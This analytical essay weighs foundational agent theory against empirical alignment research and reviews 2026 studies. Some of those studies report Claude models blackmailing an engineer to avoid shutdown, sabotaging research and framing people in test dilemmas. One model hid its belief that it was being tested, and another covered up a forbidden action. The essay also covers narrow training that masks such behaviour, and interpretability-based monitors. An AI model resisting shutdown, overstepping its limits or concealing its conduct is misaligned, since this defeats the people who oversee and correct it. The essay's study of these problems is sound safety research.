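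The example of Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, works less well, because people had by then been putting probability to practical use for well over a hundred years. Soares says earlier mathematicians kept reasoning themselves into paradoxes, which earned the subject the nickname "theory of misfortune". But Pascal and Fermat calculated odds correctly in 1654, and insurers had set premiums from tables of deaths since the eighteenth century.

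Working technology has often preceded the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796, before anyone knew what a virus was. Some foundational work has also gone mostly unused. AI researchers spent decades formalising common-sense knowledge in logic, but today's leading models rely on almost none of it. A list of only successful theorists is therefore little help in estimating how often theorists succeed.

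A defender of Soares can reply that the steam engine is a poor model for safety. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers learned from them. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air, although the design had passed its maker's tests. Investigators then pressurised a fuselage thousands of times in a water tank and found metal fatigue. Learning from accidents works well when people can redesign the machine afterwards, but it fails if nobody recovers from the first accident. So the historical record supports early theory mainly for people who already think a single AGI failure could be irreversible.

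### Christiano's case for working with known methods

Researchers at MIRI thought the most likely way to build an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what people intend, was to first understand intelligence much more deeply. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that AGI might arrive without such understanding, perhaps by applying far more computing power to existing learning methods. He called this "prosaic" AGI, estimated its probability at more than 10%, and argued that it should be the largest focus of alignment research.

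He did not expect prosaic AGI to be safe by default. His example is an automated company trained by a learning algorithm to maximise profit. It might beat its human competitors by selling cheaper goods, but also by influencing governments and extorting rivals. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept control of its computers. He knew of no ready method for training such a system to act on the shareholders' wishes instead of an easily calculated number.

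But he thought researchers could begin at once. Not knowing the details of the eventual system would hold them back less than it seems. If the most likely of several possible architectures has a probability of 40%, researchers who work on it have a 40% chance that their work applies. Waiting to learn the right architecture would therefore make each hour of work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as useful. A later AGI would also probably reuse some of today's techniques, even if it contained new ideas. And safety work matters most if AGI comes soon, when it is most likely to be prosaic.

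Christiano responded to MIRI's pessimism by pointing out that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out everything anyone might try. Showing that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible would itself be valuable, because it would give governments and companies a strong reason to hold back.

AI has advanced mostly through larger networks, more data and more computing power, which favours Christiano's view of how it would develop. His 10% estimate now looks low.

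Yudkowsky disputes Christiano's proposal to combine many copies of a weak but safe system into a strong one. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he doubts that many not very bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running AGI code that they did not understand. He compares them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but cannot use those rules to order the food he likes. The code would then determine what the whole system did, however safe its parts were. Christiano answers that misalignment has specific causes in how a system optimises. He would build weak agents without those causes, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

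Yudkowsky also doubted that such a complicated scheme would work on the first try. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies just as much to the first AGI that anyone builds from a new theory of intelligence.

### Do idealised agents point in the wrong direction?

Readers of Soares's essay objected that unlimited computing power is a bad starting assumption. Jacob Cannell compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine a few simple principles with many special-case approximations. They judge a new technique by how the pictures look and don't try to prove that it is better. He suspected that assuming a Jupiter-sized computer may itself make problems seem impossible. An agent with that much computing power tries to predict the distant future in full, and a goal is much harder to define over such a vast model. Cannell proposed instead testing safety early on a population of a hundred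 childlike AIs and copying the safest designs as the population grew.

Another reader applied this to the diamond example. AIXI can look for one true model of everything, so it makes sense to ask what happens when the true model contains no carbon. A limited agent always uses more than one model, a rough one for most purposes and a detailed one when the extra precision is worth the time, so from the start it has to connect "carbon" in the rough model with a pattern of particles in the detailed one. Any AGI would need this ability, and its builders would probably develop it for their own reasons.

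Soares replied that he would welcome a solution that relied heavily on statistics and was not looking for an exact one. He gave the example of expert systems, whose designers could also have said that the world is messy and that only complicated rules of thumb will do. Judea Pearl and others then developed graphical models, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on each other, and these replaced a whole class of improvised rules. Soares expected more advances of this kind. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how AGI builds its many-layered models of the world, and he strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm rather than say, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time."

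Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing them nearly everywhere.

Developers today would give an answer much closer to the one Soares did not expect from the future programmer. They can train a network to answer questions about atoms, materials and factories without being able to say where it represents carbon. Soares was wrong that building such systems would require the missing concept. But his complaint about opaque world models applies quite well to these networks, so the failed forecast does not remove the safety problem.

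### Too slow to help?

Theory may be useful but arrive too late, and MIRI's history since 2015, when it had three researchers, gives this objection some force. MIRI says that foundational work on agents was its main research focus from 2013. In 2017 it moved to a new research programme with much more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this later programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was not referring to the earlier foundational work, although that continued only on a smaller scale.

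In 2023 MIRI made research a lower priority and set out to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement. Some of the staff had not expected GPT-4 to be so impressive, or the public to take warnings about extinction so seriously. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years away. On that forecast, a theory of alignment that took as long to become practical as Shannon's chess paper did would be decades late.

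Despite this change, MIRI still sees a need for foundational research. It thinks that humanity understands far too little to align such systems, and it wants a halt because the research needs more time. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should produce technical work, including theory, to support regulators. Someone who accepts Christiano's position can instead conclude from the same history that twenty years of work by committed people produced little that anyone could use on a real system.

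Theoretical work might now go faster because AI can do some of it. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. People can confidently delegate proofs to AI because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the checker can't tell whether a definition of "safe" or "diamond" means what people wanted. Soares thought people had to solve such problems themselves, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one.

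### Could the theory speed up AGI?

Understanding how to build an AGI in principle may also help people build an unsafe one. Soares himself gives some evidence for this when he writes that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which described an ideal reinforcement learner, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. He also suspected that an ideal method for many-layered world models would be easier to turn into a practical program than Solomonoff induction. If so, such a method would have been useful to every AI company.

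MIRI's safeguard was to choose problems that ordinary AI research would neglect. This works better for some topics than others. Companies have little commercial use for a proof that an agent can trust its successor, but they would all like a better world model.

The risk seems to have been small so far, since the theory of ideal agents did not drive most recent progress, though the theory's limited influence is also discouraging. More practical safety research carries the same risk, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

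### How far does alignment training carry over?

Much of the case for foundational research would be less urgent if developers could train good behaviour in a few situations and rely on it everywhere else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether they can at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas, where Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the new experiments, the researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

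| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them while reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting. In that training data, a user describes her own dilemma and the model gives advice in a chat, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and can act using software tools. Training on advice matched the best result with 28 times less data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why, and without this step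 the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, without demonstrations of how to behave in the dilemmas. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They think Claude 4 had misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so on unfamiliar tasks with tools it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

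These results favour Christiano. Nobody needed a theory of agents to get them, and good behaviour spread to situations quite unlike the training data.

They also contain a clear case of what Soares feared. Training directly on near-copies of the tests reduced the measured problem but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can hide a problem without removing it.

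The researchers cannot predict which training will carry over to new situations. They found the good methods by trying many variants, and several results surprised them. Two models can both learn to refuse blackmail in training but behave differently in other situations, just as two functions can agree on three examples and disagree on the fourth. A theory that explains how a network will generalise would be very useful foundational research, though it would describe trained networks rather than ideal agents.

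In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the approach relies on a test to measure success, which each of these problems already had and which a failure that nobody has described would lack.

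Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for an Anthropic team on 3 December. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that only some training carries over. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones.

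### Understanding one network at a time

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, offers a different kind of understanding from MIRI's. Its most ambitious version aimed to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce everything it does. Lindsey reports that such a complete account has proven difficult. His team has moved to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

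One reason foundational research is seen as urgent is that models' written reasoning, which developers have relied on reading, is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

The most relevant new tool for the diamond problem translates a network's internal activity into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to make the recovery accurate, so the description has to contain the information needed to do this. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find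 cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This is a partial, practical version of the inspectable world model that Soares wanted, and it came from experiments rather than from solving the brute-force problem. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. According to Lindsey, tools like this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, though they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Reading what a network represents is also easier than building an agent whose goal stays attached to that representation under a powerful search.

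Fully explaining how neural networks work may be easier than it looks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model made sense, but he finds that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about single neurons, researchers would still have to explain how billions of them together pursue a goal.

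### Who does foundational work now?

Research on ideal agents has largely moved away from MIRI. Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Cole Wyeth all worked on *From AGI to ASI* at Google DeepMind. Wyeth and Hutter have also studied what goes wrong when AIXI treats itself as part of the world. The recent papers on embedded prediction, agents that defer to a mentor, and shutdown as a goal belong to the same line of research. MIRI said in its strategy update that it would keep supporting some technical work.

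A newer line of theory starts from trained networks rather than a planet-sized computer. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay for the Iliad Fellowship, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) asks what a "circuit" inside a network is. Researchers use the word for a group of parts that together perform a function, but they do not agree on how to tell where one circuit ends and another begins. He first hoped to explain which circuits survive training, as biologists explain which animals survive, but came to think that defining a circuit was the hard part. The definition is a missing concept in Soares's sense.

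Very little of the theory of ideal agents is identifiable in engineering practice. No leading company is known to train its models with reflective oracles, logical induction or a proof about a successor. The methods that Anthropic describes using, such as training on ethical advice and translating internal activity into text, came from experiments with language models. But the older theory does seem to have influenced what people test for. Long before anyone could test the idea on a language model, theorists argued that a capable agent would have a reason to resist being switched off, and the blackmail tests check for that behaviour.
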